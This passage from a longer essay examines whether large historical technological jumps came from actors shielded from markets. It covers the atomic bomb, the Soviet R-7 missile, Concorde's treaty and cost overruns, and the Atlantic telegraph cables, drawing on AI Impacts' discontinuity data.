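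A company might pay that to beat a rival to a patent, but only if it expected the earlier sales to cover the cost. The bomb had no sales, and in December 1941 Conant told the scientists that only its military value justified the effort. Smyth records Conant's view that if atomic bombs would decide the war, there was "virtually no limit" to what the country should spend on them.

The government also skipped the pilot plants that normally come between a laboratory and a factory, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls a violation of all manufacturing practices. As a result, the full-size plants shut down repeatedly and needed constant troubleshooting. Commercial firms ran those plants (DuPont made the plutonium, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman handled uranium), so companies were capable of the work, but they could not have risked their own money on it.

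The atomic bomb project got more money whenever it needed it. The Congressional Research Service cites a first estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944, about a fifteenth of the eventual cost. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque, though they knew almost nothing about what they were buying. Economists say a project has a *soft budget constraint* when someone covers each overspend. By contrast, the *Great Eastern* cost a little over twice its estimate, and the overrun ruined its first company.

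The bomb project never had to earn money, but it still had to compete with tanks and ships for resources. In June 1942, Bush, Conant and an army general warned that it would take scientists and scarce materials from other war work, and they advised starting with the parts that would interfere least.

### The Soviet missile

In May 1954 the Soviet government ordered the R-7 from the design bureau led by the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev. The missile was meant to carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. American bombers could reach Soviet territory from bases in allied countries, but the Soviet Union had no such bases near America.

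As a hedge, Moscow also ordered two winged missiles from other bureaus, which would have flown the distance like very fast pilotless aircraft. The United States similarly pursued the Atlas ballistic missile, the Titan in case Atlas failed, and a winged missile called Navaho. American commitment had come late. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* describes air force leaders of the 1940s as ambivalent, because they saw the missile's potential but also a challenge to their bombers. The Soviet R-7 made its first successful long-range flight in August 1957 and two months later launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

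### How far ahead the two weapons were

Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Based on these rounded figures, that jump would have taken about 5,600 years at the earlier exponential rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses dated records and estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 with other ways of drawing the earlier trend.

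The missile cut the shortest time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes, according to Grace. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* measures the same change as a rise from 288 knots, the speed of a 1945 airliner, to roughly 10,000 knots, equal to around 500 years of progress at the previous rate. The first missiles' exact speed is uncertain, but this hardly matters, since a missile slow enough to bring the jump below 100 years would have had a range of less than 300 kilometres.

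The available estimates, though based on thin evidence, don't suggest that the atomic bomb suddenly made explosive power cheaper. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that making one more early plutonium bomb cost $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT in 1920. Including the project's development costs, spread over the first nine bombs, raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. The TNT price covers only the explosive in a conventional bomb, and the price of the nuclear bomb rests on what the pilot told an admiral just before taking off to drop it on Nagasaki.

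This is roughly what Christiano's economic argument would predict, since he expects smooth progress in value for money but allows for jumps on other measures. But a ton of explosive is worth more to an air force if one aircraft can deliver it. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano compares the cost per person killed and estimates that the wartime bombs were competitive with firebombing, even including development costs. He thinks nuclear bombs were about ten times cheaper by 1950. Progress on that measure was fast, but it took several years and a much larger stockpile.

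### Physics set the size of the jump

Nuclear reactions release far more energy per kilogram than chemical ones. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, lists TNT at 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and uranium at about 80 million, with a large gap between the best chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear source. That gap made a large jump possible but did not guarantee one. Jet-powered cars could in principle go much faster than piston-engined ones, but the first jet car to beat them was only slightly faster.

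A weak nuclear bomb would have been hard to make at first, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass. In a small lump of uranium or plutonium, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another atom, and the reaction dies out. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. There is no nuclear explosion below the critical mass, but passing it quickly enough produces an enormous one.

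The scientists could have done a much worse job and still made one of the largest leaps on record. According to his memorandum, Groves expected in April 1945 that the plutonium bomb would equal only 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT, because the scientists had run into difficulties. The bomb weighed a little under five tons, so even at 4,000 tons it would have been more than 800 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and over 4,000 years ahead of trend.

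A commenter on Grace's essay objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A badly made bomb can blow itself apart early, and the United States later built one, the Davy Crockett, with the force of about ten tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 25 kilograms, so it was hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Its designers also had more than a decade of experience. The objection weakens the claim that the first bomb had to destroy a city, but it does little to weaken the claim that power per kilogram jumped.

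The size of the jump didn't depend on the budget either. Grace argues that if people had spent only a little at a time on nuclear weapons for centuries, they would have had no bombs for a long time and then suddenly had powerful ones. Other countries later built theirs for much less, and America's extra spending mostly got it the bomb sooner.

### Forecasting the missile

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone. How far it goes therefore depends on how fast it is moving when the engines stop. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, the greatest distance is:

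range = v² / g

Here v is the speed at burnout and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 kilometres, requires a burnout speed of a little over 5,000 metres per second. At the best launch angle, 45 degrees, the horizontal part of that speed is about 7,000 knots, 24 times the speed of the 1945 airliner. A ballistic missile only slightly faster than an aircraft could not have crossed the ocean.

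The range of rockets, meanwhile, was growing by some 15 per cent a year, from about 320 kilometres for the German V-2 of 1944 to about 1,200 for the Soviet R-5 of 1953. A forecaster extending that trend in 1953 would have expected a rocket to make the shortest Atlantic crossing in about 1958, and could have calculated its speed from the formula. As Grace points out, someone watching both trends could have foreseen the jump in delivery speed. Someone watching only ships and aircraft would have had no warning, much as someone watching only ocean liners would have missed the aeroplane's crossing in 1919.

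The R-7 was about seven years ahead of the rocket trend. It flew about 6,000 kilometres in August 1957, when the line through the two earlier missiles gives about 2,200. Two missiles make only a rough trend, but seven years is far less than the famous 500-year jump, which came mostly from comparing a rocket with an airliner.

The size of the jump also depended on the choice of a ballistic missile. The rival winged missiles were meant to fly at about three times the speed of sound, or roughly 1,700 knots. If one of them had crossed first, the jump would have been smaller than the 2,314 knots that AI Impacts calculates for a century of progress.

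Insulation from the market more plausibly explains the rocket trend itself. Aircraft could carry mail and passengers over short distances while they improved, but a rocket that flew 300 kilometres and destroyed itself had no commercial use. Governments paid for the V-2 and its successors while rockets were still too weak to cross an ocean. A company would have needed a reason other than commercial use to keep developing them until 1957. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) counts the V-2's 1942 altitude record as 120 years early.

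### Germany had a state programme too

Germany's wartime nuclear programme is a useful check on the American case, because it had no customers either. Its physicists had much of the same knowledge. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) notes that scientists in the United States, Britain and Germany each recognised the value of plutonium for a bomb in about 1939 or 1940. But when the war ended, Germany had not even achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

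Wellerstein thinks the scientists' mistakes matter less than the fact that Germany never came close to building the industry a bomb required. The German and American governments were both prepared to stop a weapons project if it would finish too late to affect the war. By mid-1942 the German authorities had concluded that a bomb would come too late, while at about the same time Bush and Conant were telling Roosevelt that one might arrive soon enough to matter.

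Britain was insulated from the market and convinced that a bomb would work, but according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), it could not spare the resources while fighting for survival. The American, British and German governments were all free of the market and faced the same critical mass, so neither fact can explain why only the United States succeeded during the war. Money, spare industrial capacity and the decision to use them can explain it. The comparison is imperfect because Germany had also driven out many of its physicists and was under heavy bombing.

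Publicly funded programmes can also fail without a war. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the United States spent $118 billion on energy technology between 1974 and 2008, compared with $22 billion on the Manhattan Project, both in 2008 dollars. It says that people generally regard the energy programmes of the 1970s as less successful. One difference it identifies is that the government used the bomb itself, whereas private buyers had to want the new energy technology. This is some evidence that insulation from the market helps, provided that it extends to the final product. But the energy programmes also had several conflicting goals, and they had no threshold to cross that would bring a thousandfold improvement.

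### An enemy in place of a competitor

A state insulated from the market can still fear that a military rival will get there first. This fear can push harder than commercial competition, since the loser may lose a war rather than sales. It made Conant's parallel plants look reasonable. The Soviet state had a poor record in civilian invention, where it faced no such pressure.

Rival states also copy each other, as companies do. Groves reported in April 1945 that the Soviet Union had been trying to get information about the project since early 1943, partly through spies. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

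But secrecy makes it hard to know how well a military rival is doing, whereas a company can buy its competitor's product and look up the price. The Allies did not learn how little the Germans had achieved until an intelligence mission followed their armies into Europe in 1944, when spending on the project was near its peak. The project continued anyway, which shows that a project can outlast the rivalry that justified starting it. In his 1945 memorandum Groves wrote that the target had always been Japan, which is hard to reconcile with Conant's reasoning in 1942. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* observes that officials sometimes stressed the fear of Germany because it was easier to defend than the project's later stages.

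Military competition also does little to keep prices down, and it is slow to expose a weapon's flaws. According to New Space Economy, the R-7 could take 20 hours to prepare for launch, and its launch sites were too large to hide from American spy planes. It was therefore poorly suited to answering a sudden attack. It entered service in 1959 and better missiles soon replaced it, but by then the Soviet state had already paid for it. The rocket proved much more useful for launching satellites and, from 1961, people.

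## Concorde: a technical success that almost no airline bought

The American and Soviet governments planned to use the bomb and the R-7 themselves. Britain and France paid for Concorde, an airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, but they needed airlines to buy it, and only their own national airlines did.

### Why two governments built it

In March 1959 a committee of British government researchers and aircraft companies recommended an airliner that could carry about 150 passengers across the Atlantic at 1,200 miles an hour or more. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) combines a history of the project with a 1998 discussion among people who had worked on it. One of them, Nick Gardner, who had been responsible for estimating the development cost, recalled that the committee consisted essentially of engineers, with no economists. The committee expected development to cost £75 million to £95 million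 and predicted a market for 150 to 500 aircraft.

Britain first asked the United States to share the work, but the Americans wanted a steel aircraft that would fly at about Mach 3, three times the speed of sound. The British preferred Mach 2, which was slow enough for an aluminium airframe. They turned to France, whose engineers had independently arrived at the same slender triangular wing. *The Road to Concorde* (2002) argues that this technical agreement mattered less than the weakness of Britain's position after the Americans turned it down.

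The Cabinet committee that examined the proposal in 1962 felt that it could not be justified on normal economic grounds. Henry Brooke, a Treasury minister, worried that neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state-owned long-haul airline, would invest their own money. Peter Baldwin, then a Cabinet official, remembered the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settling the matter by saying that he would not let President de Gaulle do it alone. Baldwin was speaking 36 years later, but the Cabinet papers also show that ministers went ahead without a commercial case.

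Julian Amery, the aviation minister, was more hopeful in public. He told Parliament that the aircraft had every chance of winning a substantial part of the world market (Hansard, 1962). When one MP reminded him that the Seaslug missile had cost £40 million against an estimate of £1.5 million, and asked what Concorde would really cost, Amery called him "rather pessimistic".

The British government was largely an indifferent actor. It wanted prestige, closer ties with Europe and an aircraft industry that could compete with America's. The companies that built Concorde were shielded actors, and their protection grew over time.

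### A treaty with no way out

Amery signed the treaty with France on 29 November 1962. The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has seven short articles. They divide the work, spending and sales proceeds equally between the two countries, and contain no provision for withdrawal. The July 1962 draft had covered only further studies, which the Treasury had capped at £50,000.

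Those involved gave different reasons for the missing clause. Peter Thorneycroft, who had done most of the negotiating, told his private secretary that nobody could start something so large with the French by assuming they would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that Britain had left the clause out deliberately, expecting the French to back out. Sakade adds in *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* that a treaty registered with the United Nations gave both countries some protection against American pressure. These explanations are compatible, and in all of them the purpose was to make stopping difficult.

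The treaty completed a shield with three layers:

- **The manufacturers.** The governments paid for most of the development. Ministers had expected the companies to finance production, but admitted in 1966 that this would not happen. The British government lent £125 million for production in 1968 and raised the loan to £350 million in 1972.
- **The airline.** The British government underwrote BOAC's commitment until flight trials could show whether the aircraft suited it.
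- **The governments.** Each risked having to compensate the other if it left.

The companies and the airline therefore had little to lose by continuing. The governments were losing the money but could be sued if they stopped.

### What it cost

Hansard (1974) gives the estimated cost of development, for both countries together, at several dates.

| Date of estimate | Money of the day | 1962 prices |
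|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | £150–170 million | £150–170 million |
| 1964 | £275 million | £250 million |
| January 1970 | £730 million | £478 million |
| October 1970 | £825 million | £523 million |
| December 1973 | £1,065 million | £575 million |

The development estimate grew by a factor of 3.4 to 3.8 in constant prices. The final figure in Hansard (1981) was £1,126 million in money of the day, 6 per cent above the last estimate in the table, so the final cost in real terms was probably a little under four times the original estimate. Owen repeats a participant's remark that Concorde exceeded its estimate by about 1,000 per cent, from £170 million to over £1,700 million. That comparison includes inflation and must also include production, since development alone never cost that much.

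Production lost money as well. By the end of 1979 the British manufacturers had spent £368 million on it and received £147 million. The net cost to British public funds by the end of 1980, including development and support, was £2,007 million at 1979 prices, according to Hansard's *Written Answers* (1981).

Much of the growth came from the aircraft's very small margins. Concorde weighed about 400,000 pounds at take-off, but half of that was fuel and only 25,000 pounds was payload. A 1 per cent increase in total weight would therefore use up 16 per cent of the payload unless the engineers found more thrust and fuel. Gardner described how a heavier aircraft needed larger wheels, which no longer fitted inside the wing. The engineers added a bulge to the wing, which increased drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel, a heavier structure to hold it, and even larger wheels. They had to redesign the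 whole aircraft at least twice.

In 1967 Peter Champion, who worked for the British manufacturer, used the record of earlier projects to predict that Concorde's final weight would be 400,000 pounds. It was 405,000. His forecast of the company's costs was also far more accurate than any other he knew of, and his managing director told him to tear the paper up. The economist David Henderson, who had worked in the aviation ministry, thought the problem went beyond one company. *When Missions Fail* (2023) summarises his argument that state engineers who favoured such projects had a monopoly on advice to ministers.

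### Orders that were not orders

By May 1967, 16 airlines had taken 74 options on Concorde. The options only reserved places in the delivery queue, and Sir George Edwards, who ran the British manufacturer, called them "phoney orders". An airline that feared its rivals might fly supersonic had good reason to reserve a place, whether or not it expected to buy the aircraft.

Pan American gave up its options to buy Concorde in January 1973, and the other airlines soon followed. By then large subsonic jets were in service and public opposition to noise was growing. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying supersonically over land, although Amery had told Parliament that the sonic boom would not prevent such flights. Fuel prices rose later that year, making Concorde even harder to sell.

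The manufacturers built 16 production aircraft, in addition to four prototypes and pre-production models. BOAC ordered five and Air France four. Fourteen entered service, seven with Air France and seven with BOAC's successor, British Airways, because the governments handed over the ones they could not sell. At the 1998 discussion the journalist Peter Jay said the true market was nil because nobody had paid for the aircraft. W. D. Lowe of British Airways objected that his airline had paid £160 million for its first five. But the state owned British Airways at the time, and in 1979 it let the airline write off the cost in exchange for 80 per cent of any future surplus from Concorde, though no surplus appeared under that arrangement.

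### Who tried to stop it

British ministers repeatedly looked for a way out of the project. Sir Philip Jones, who worked on it in government from 1967 to 1973, remembered them reviewing it every three to six months.

| When | Who considered stopping | Why the project continued |
|---|---|---|
| June 1961 | Selwyn Lloyd, the chancellor | He suggested announcing its end, but left it out of his statement in July |
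| June 1964 | The Conservative Cabinet | Ministers thought withdrawal politically impracticable at that time, and lost an election before their next review |
| October 1964 to January 1965 | The new Labour government | Its lawyers expected to lose if France sued |
| 1970–71 | Edward Heath's Conservative government | It feared a lawsuit and wanted French goodwill while negotiating to join the European Economic Community |
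| March to July 1974 | Harold Wilson's Labour government | France refused to cancel, and the two countries agreed to stop at 16 aircraft |

In 1964 the lawyers thought Britain might owe about £200 million in damages if it withdrew. Its half of the estimated development cost was then less than £140 million, so continuing looked cheaper, but that estimate was far too low. Denza also explained that the damages would rise with the cost of the aircraft, because Britain would have to cover France's losses. If France finished Concorde alone, Britain might still have to pay half the cost and get none of the credit.

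It is uncertain whether France would have sued. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister in 1964, later received strong hints that the French had been about to give in. He thought Britain could have arranged "a quiet funeral" for Concorde by approaching the French privately instead of making a public announcement. Handel Davies, who dealt with French officials at the time, was convinced they would have gone to court. Either way, the threat protected the project because British ministers believed it.

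The Cabinet papers show that Heath's ministers continued with Concorde because of France, although they understood that future spending would be lost. The Cabinet secretary, Burke Trend, had reached that conclusion in September 1970, even on the most favourable assumptions and setting aside everything already spent. The ministers' reasoning therefore differs from what people sometimes call the "Concorde fallacy", which is continuing with something because of the money already spent on it.

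In March 1974 Tony Benn, the industry secretary, told Parliament that stopping production would cost Britain £80 million over the next four years, according to Hansard (1974). Finishing 16 aircraft would cost £245 million if there were no orders beyond the existing nine. British Airways also expected to lose £110 million by flying its Concordes for ten years. On these figures, stopping was cheaper unless France won more than about £275 million in damages. In 1970 government lawyers had put the possible damages at £40 million to £230 million, in 1970 pounds, which were worth more. Sakade concludes that continuing cost Britain more than the penalty would have. That seems likely, although the difference would have been small if damages had reached the top of the lawyers' range.

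Benn also had a reason to keep the project alive, because he represented Bristol, where 9,000 people worked on Concorde. In July Wilson and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, agreed to complete the 16 aircraft. Britain finally got a clear right to refuse to build more.

### Three other aircraft

In June 1963 President Kennedy also committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner, with both public and private money. Boeing won the contract in 1966, and airlines took 122 options on its design, compared with 74 on Concorde. Congress ended the project in March 1971 by voting against further funding, largely because of environmental concerns. Boeing had been as well insulated from customers as Concorde's makers, but its project depended on continued funding from Congress, which could withdraw without breaking a treaty.

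The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. The Soviet state ordered it, built it and owned the airline that flew it, so it was even better protected from the market than Concorde. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris air show in 1973. Regular passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata began in November 1977 and ended the following June, soon after another crashed on a test flight. Protection from the market did not solve the plane's technical problems, and the Soviet state ended passenger service much sooner than Britain and France did.

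Boeing's 747 shows that a company exposed to the market could also take an enormous risk. Boeing launched the aircraft in 1966 with an order from Pan American for 25, and borrowed so heavily to build it that failure might have ruined the company. It sold more than 1,500. Boeing gambled on size, which lowered the cost per seat, while Concorde's makers gambled that passengers would pay for speed. The 747's designers put the cockpit above the main deck so that the aircraft could carry freight if supersonic airliners took its passengers. The 747 was also easier to develop. Owen reports that it needed fewer than 1,500 hours of flight testing, compared with about 5,500 for Concorde.

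### Was Concorde a leap?

AI Impacts counts Concorde as a 19-year discontinuity in the speed of human travel across the Atlantic, based on a crossing at 1,035 knots in 1973. This is a moderate jump rather than a large one. AI Impacts found no earlier supersonic crossing but said it could not rule one out.

On 26 May 1961 an American B-58 bomber flew from New York to Paris at an average of 1,753 kilometres an hour (947 knots), according to FAI's *William R. Payne (USA)*, an entry in the official register of aviation records. NZPA-Reuter's *Three-Hour Crossing* reported that the bomber refuelled in the air. AI Impacts counts any crossing that a person made or could have made, so this flight belongs in its data.

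Including the B-58 reduces Concorde's jump to less than a year of progress. Concorde was only 88 knots faster, and 12 years had passed. Between 1919 and 1945, before jets, the record rose by about 7 knots a year, and even at that slow rate, gaining 88 knots would take less than 13 years. Concorde may never have held the record. The SR-71, an American spy plane, crossed at about 1,570 knots in 1974, but it had been based at Beale Air Force Base since January 1966, as Trujillo (2014) notes in *This week in Beale History*.

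Measured only by the speed of airline travel, Concorde would again represent a jump of perhaps twenty years. It could also fly unusually far at Mach 2. Etienne Fage, who studied the idea for the French air ministry, recalled that a bomber of the late 1950s could fly perhaps a thousand miles at that speed, while an airliner needed to fly about three thousand. Supersonic range without refuelling might show a larger leap, but AI Impacts has not measured it.

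Concorde was famous, technically brilliant and ruinous, but it was not a large measured leap. It therefore adds nothing to the share of such leaps made by insulated actors, and as one of their attempts it lowers their success rate.

### After 2003

Concorde became a working service. British Airways took over the support costs in 1984 and, with the purchase price written off and fares high, made an operating profit. The last flight, from London to Bristol, was on 26 November 2003 (Michigan Public, 2023). The remaining aircraft went to museums and supersonic passenger travel ended, whereas the *Great Eastern* was eventually followed by larger ships.

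Boom Supersonic, an American company, is the leading contender to bring back supersonic passenger flights. Its small test aircraft, the XB-1, has flown faster than sound several times (National Geographic, *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back*, 2026). The planned airliner, Overture, would fly at Mach 1.7. In November 2026 Boom ran the core of its engine for the first time. The company also intends to use this core in turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres (Kardoudi, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, 2026). Boom therefore has a second market for its most difficult component, which Concorde's makers did not. Boom had aimed to have Overture ready in 2029, but Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, says it will take longer (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

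## Ten jumps of more than a century, sorted by who paid

The *Great Eastern*, the bomb, the missile and Concorde are famous cases, which are a poor basis for a general claim. AI Impacts' list of ten large robust discontinuities is a better basis because its researchers measured the jumps without regard to who had paid for them. Sorting the ten by who paid tests whether insulated actors made most of the large leaps.

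### How common such jumps are

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. It found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them at least a century. Only 14 of the 39 were robust, and those 14 came from ten events, because one event can produce jumps in several trends. The pyramid of Djoser counts three times, under three definitions of the tallest structure.

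Of the trends, 32 per cent contained a large robust jump. The share among all technological trends is probably lower, since the researchers picked trends they thought likely to jump. Even in these trends, such jumps made up only 1.4 per cent of new records on average, and 14 per cent of total progress.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere avoided that selection in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking his 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't looking for jumps. His counts of 12 and four imply that 24 per cent or 8 per cent of technologies ever make a big jump. The higher figure is probably too high, because AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found jumps in three, while Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausibly big.

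### The ten by payer

The table classifies each actor by what it expected beforehand. A question mark shows that the classification is doubtful.

| Jump and its size in years | Who paid | Aim | Expected return | Actual return | Kind of actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC (8,500) | The Egyptian king | A royal tomb | No income | No income | Indifferent (?) |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 (about 400) | Shareholders | Carrying passengers and freight | A profit | Heavy losses | Mistaken |
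| First Atlantic cable, 1858 (2,085) | Shareholders, with some state help | Selling messages | Over 40% a year | Loss of the whole investment | Mistaken |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 (1,335) | Shareholders | Selling messages | Over 50% a year | Over 25% a year | Disciplined |
| Paris Gun, 1918 (227) | The German state | Frightening Paris | No income | No income | Indifferent |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 (351) | Governments, aircraft makers and a newspaper | A prize and publicity | £10,000 | £10,000 | Mixed (?) |
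| George Washington Bridge, 1931 (132) | Bondholders and two US states | A road crossing | Tolls to repay the debt | Tolls near the cost of interest at first | Disciplined, partly shielded (?) |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 (about 7,000) | The US government | Winning a war | No income | No income | Indifferent |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 (about 500) | The Soviet government | Reaching America | No income | No income | Indifferent |
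| YBCO superconductor, 1987 (140) | Mostly public research grants | Knowledge | No income for the funders | No income for the funders | Shielded |

Djoser's pyramid is a doubtful example because Egypt had no commercial builders of tall structures, so there was no market discipline for a king to be insulated from. The size of the jump is also uncertain. It is calculated from two earlier structures, 5 and 13 metres tall, and Grace is unsure about the second, a ziggurat whose temple may have doubled its height. If the ziggurat was 26 metres tall, Djoser's 62.5-metre pyramid would be about 1,800 years early instead of 8,500.

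Several parties paid for the Atlantic flight. By buying bombers during the First World War, governments had funded much of the progress behind the aeroplane that John Alcock and Arthur Brown modified. The *Daily Mail* put up the prize, a reasonable expense for a newspaper that wanted a good story. The entrants and their backers were disciplined by the risk of losing their money, but the prize did not depend on what passengers would pay to cross the ocean.

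The Paris Gun is a much clearer case. It shelled Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 42 kilometres. Grace puts the previous altitude record at around one mile, but balloons had passed four miles by 1804, and the 227-year figure comes from comparing the gun with a German gun of 1914 that reached about 17 kilometres. The shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but had not been worth building. If so, the gun fits the idea that insulation frees people from having to justify an expense but doesn't make them more inventive.

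YBCO, a ceramic of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, carries electricity without resistance at temperatures up to 93 kelvin. The previous record was 35 kelvin, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* notes that the accepted theory had seemed to set a limit of about 30. Public grants funded the university physicists in Houston and Alabama who found YBCO. Two physicists at IBM had found the first material in the same family a year earlier, in a laboratory that the company shielded from its customers' demands.

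Not counting doubtful cases, insulated actors made four of the ten jumps: the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons, the missile and YBCO. Including the doubtful cases of Djoser, the flight and the bridge, they made seven. The other three jumps came from companies that sold shares to people who wanted a profit. If every investor who lost money also counted as insulated, the total would be nine, with only the second cable left out. Counting ruined investors as insulated may explain much of the impression that leaps come from people who ignore the market.

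### The Atlantic cables

Cyrus Field had made a fortune in the paper business by the age of 34 and knew almost nothing about telegraphy. *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* (Hunt, 2020) describes how an engineer asked him in 1854 to back a telegraph line across Newfoundland. News took about ten days to reach New York from England, and the line would save a day or more. Businesses and news agencies already paid well to get news a day before their rivals. Field looked at his globe and wondered why the line should stop at Newfoundland instead of continuing across the Atlantic.

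His New York company won a fifty-year monopoly on landing cables on the island, then spent much of its capital just getting a line to St John's. In 1856 he went to London and helped found the Atlantic Telegraph Company, which offered 350 shares at £1,000 each and told investors to expect more than 40 per cent a year. The shares sold within weeks. Liverpool merchants were especially keen, and when Field showed some of them a sample of the cable, a broker exclaimed, "There's the thing to tell the price of cotton!" Americans bought only 27 of the 88 shares Field had reserved for them, and he had to keep the rest himself.

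The cable would be more than six times as long as any yet laid. William Thomson, a physicist on the company's board, had argued that the signal delay in a cable of a given thickness should grow with the square of its length, so six times the length would mean 36 times the delay. Brunel reportedly thought that doing the job properly would cost about £2 million. Field and his partner, the telegraph entrepreneur John Watkins Brett, settled on £350,000 because they thought they could raise no more. They also promised a working cable by the following summer. Brett later admitted that they had needed this promise to attract investors, and that the rush had caused many of the project's problems. Commercial pressure harmed the project in ways that a patient patron might have avoided.

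The British and American governments helped, but shareholders would still lose nearly everything if the cable failed. *Engineering Wonders of the World* reports that both governments granted subsidies in return for free messages. The subsidies came to 8 per cent of the company's capital and were payable only while the cable worked. The IET, a British engineering institution, records that Britain also lent the warship *Agamemnon* to lay the cable, and the United States lent the *Niagara*.

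The transatlantic cable snapped twice in August 1857 and three times the following June. The crews completed it on 5 August 1858, to celebrations on both sides of the Atlantic. A 98-word message took about 16 hours to send, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures speed for a 140-character message, which puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend. By the beginning of September, the cable's insulation had failed and it was useless.

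Field could not raise enough capital for another attempt until 1864. The next year the *Great Eastern* laid more than a thousand miles of new cable before the cable broke and its end sank. Field then founded another firm, the Anglo-American Telegraph Company, with £600,000 in capital. *Anglo-American Telegraph Company (Limited)*, an 1867 newspaper summary of the directors' report, describes a contract that tied the cable manufacturer's payment to results. The manufacturer would receive £500,000 for making the new cable and trying to lay it, another £100,000 only if it succeeded, and £137,140 in shares of the older company only if it also recovered and finished the broken cable. *Anglo-American Telegraph Co*, an entry in Grace's Guide, a history of British industry, reports that the manufacturer also took shares in the new company.

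The new company's investors also hoped for high returns. *The Tariff Through the Atlantic Cable*, a newspaper article of October 1866, reprints a forecast that one cable would bring in £540,000 a year. The forecast assumed five words a minute, day and night, for 300 days a year, at five shillings a word, and would have given the company an annual return of more than 50 per cent on its capital. The company instead charged £1 a word, because a telegraph engineer had warned Field that cheaper messages would overload the line.

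In the summer of 1866 the *Great Eastern* laid the new cable and completed the old one. Each could carry 100 letters a minute, compared with the 25 to 40 assumed in the prospectus. The company earned £81,880 net in its first five months. The directors put the rate of profit above 25 per cent a year, but the five-month earnings work out to an annual rate of about 33 per cent on the full capital.

This second cable is the best counterexample among the ten. Private investors paid for it, customers wanted exactly what it improved, and it made money. But the 33 per cent return leaves out the cost of the earlier failures. Hunt writes that the eventual total came very close to Brunel's £2 million, and on that sum the same earnings would be about 10 per cent a year. The shareholders of 1856 had paid for lessons from which other people profited. Grace thinks that Field's persistence may have brought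 the cable forward by years, so it perhaps partly filled the role that state money played for the bomb.

The strongest case against Christiano would be a leap by a disciplined firm in a field with many competitors, and this one falls a little short of that. Many shipping lines competed to cross the Atlantic quickly, but hardly anyone was trying to lay a cable across it. The jump also owes much to a threshold, since a cable carries no messages until it spans the whole ocean. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015 on a broader measure of telecommunications, the amount of information multiplied by the distance it travels.

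### A bridge that had to pay its way

Planners had considered a road bridge across the lower Hudson since 1906, according to Bridges & Tunnels' *George Washington Bridge*. The first road crossing there, the Holland Tunnel, opened in 1927. STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* reports that by then, suburbs and cars had created a public outcry for new roads and bridges. The Port of New York Authority, a public body set up in 1921, took up the engineer Othmar Ammann's design for a span of about 3,500 feet.

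The Authority paid for the bridge mainly by selling bonds to be repaid from tolls, and New York and New Jersey advanced $5 million each. The bridge cost about $59 million and opened ahead of schedule in October 1931. About 5.5 million vehicles used it in 1932, when the toll for a car was 50 cents. That suggests an income of just under $3 million before running expenses, or nearly 5 per cent of the bridge's cost. This income was roughly enough to pay the interest on the bonds, even in one of the worst years of the Depression. Traffic later grew, and by 2016 the bridge was the busiest road bridge in the world.

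The bridge had customers and creditors but no shareholders and few rivals, and the two states had contributed their own money. A private company might have built it on similar terms. Unlike Brunel, the Authority was serving demand that already existed on both banks of the river.

Ammann's main innovation probably also saved money. Most long suspension bridges of the time had stiff trusses along the deck, and their spans were about 60 times as long as the deck was thick. Ammann relied on a theory that a long deck's own weight steadies it, so it needs less stiffening. His deck had no trusses and was 12 feet thick, and the span was about 350 times as long as the deck was thick. A thinner deck needs less steel, so the pressure to save money and the pressure to span the river both favored this design.

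The jump barely qualifies as large. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* draws a straight line through the earlier records, from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 feet in 1929, which puts the new span 132 years early. An exponential curve through the same two bridges puts it 54 years early. The paper reports that neither a line nor an exponential fits the earlier records well.

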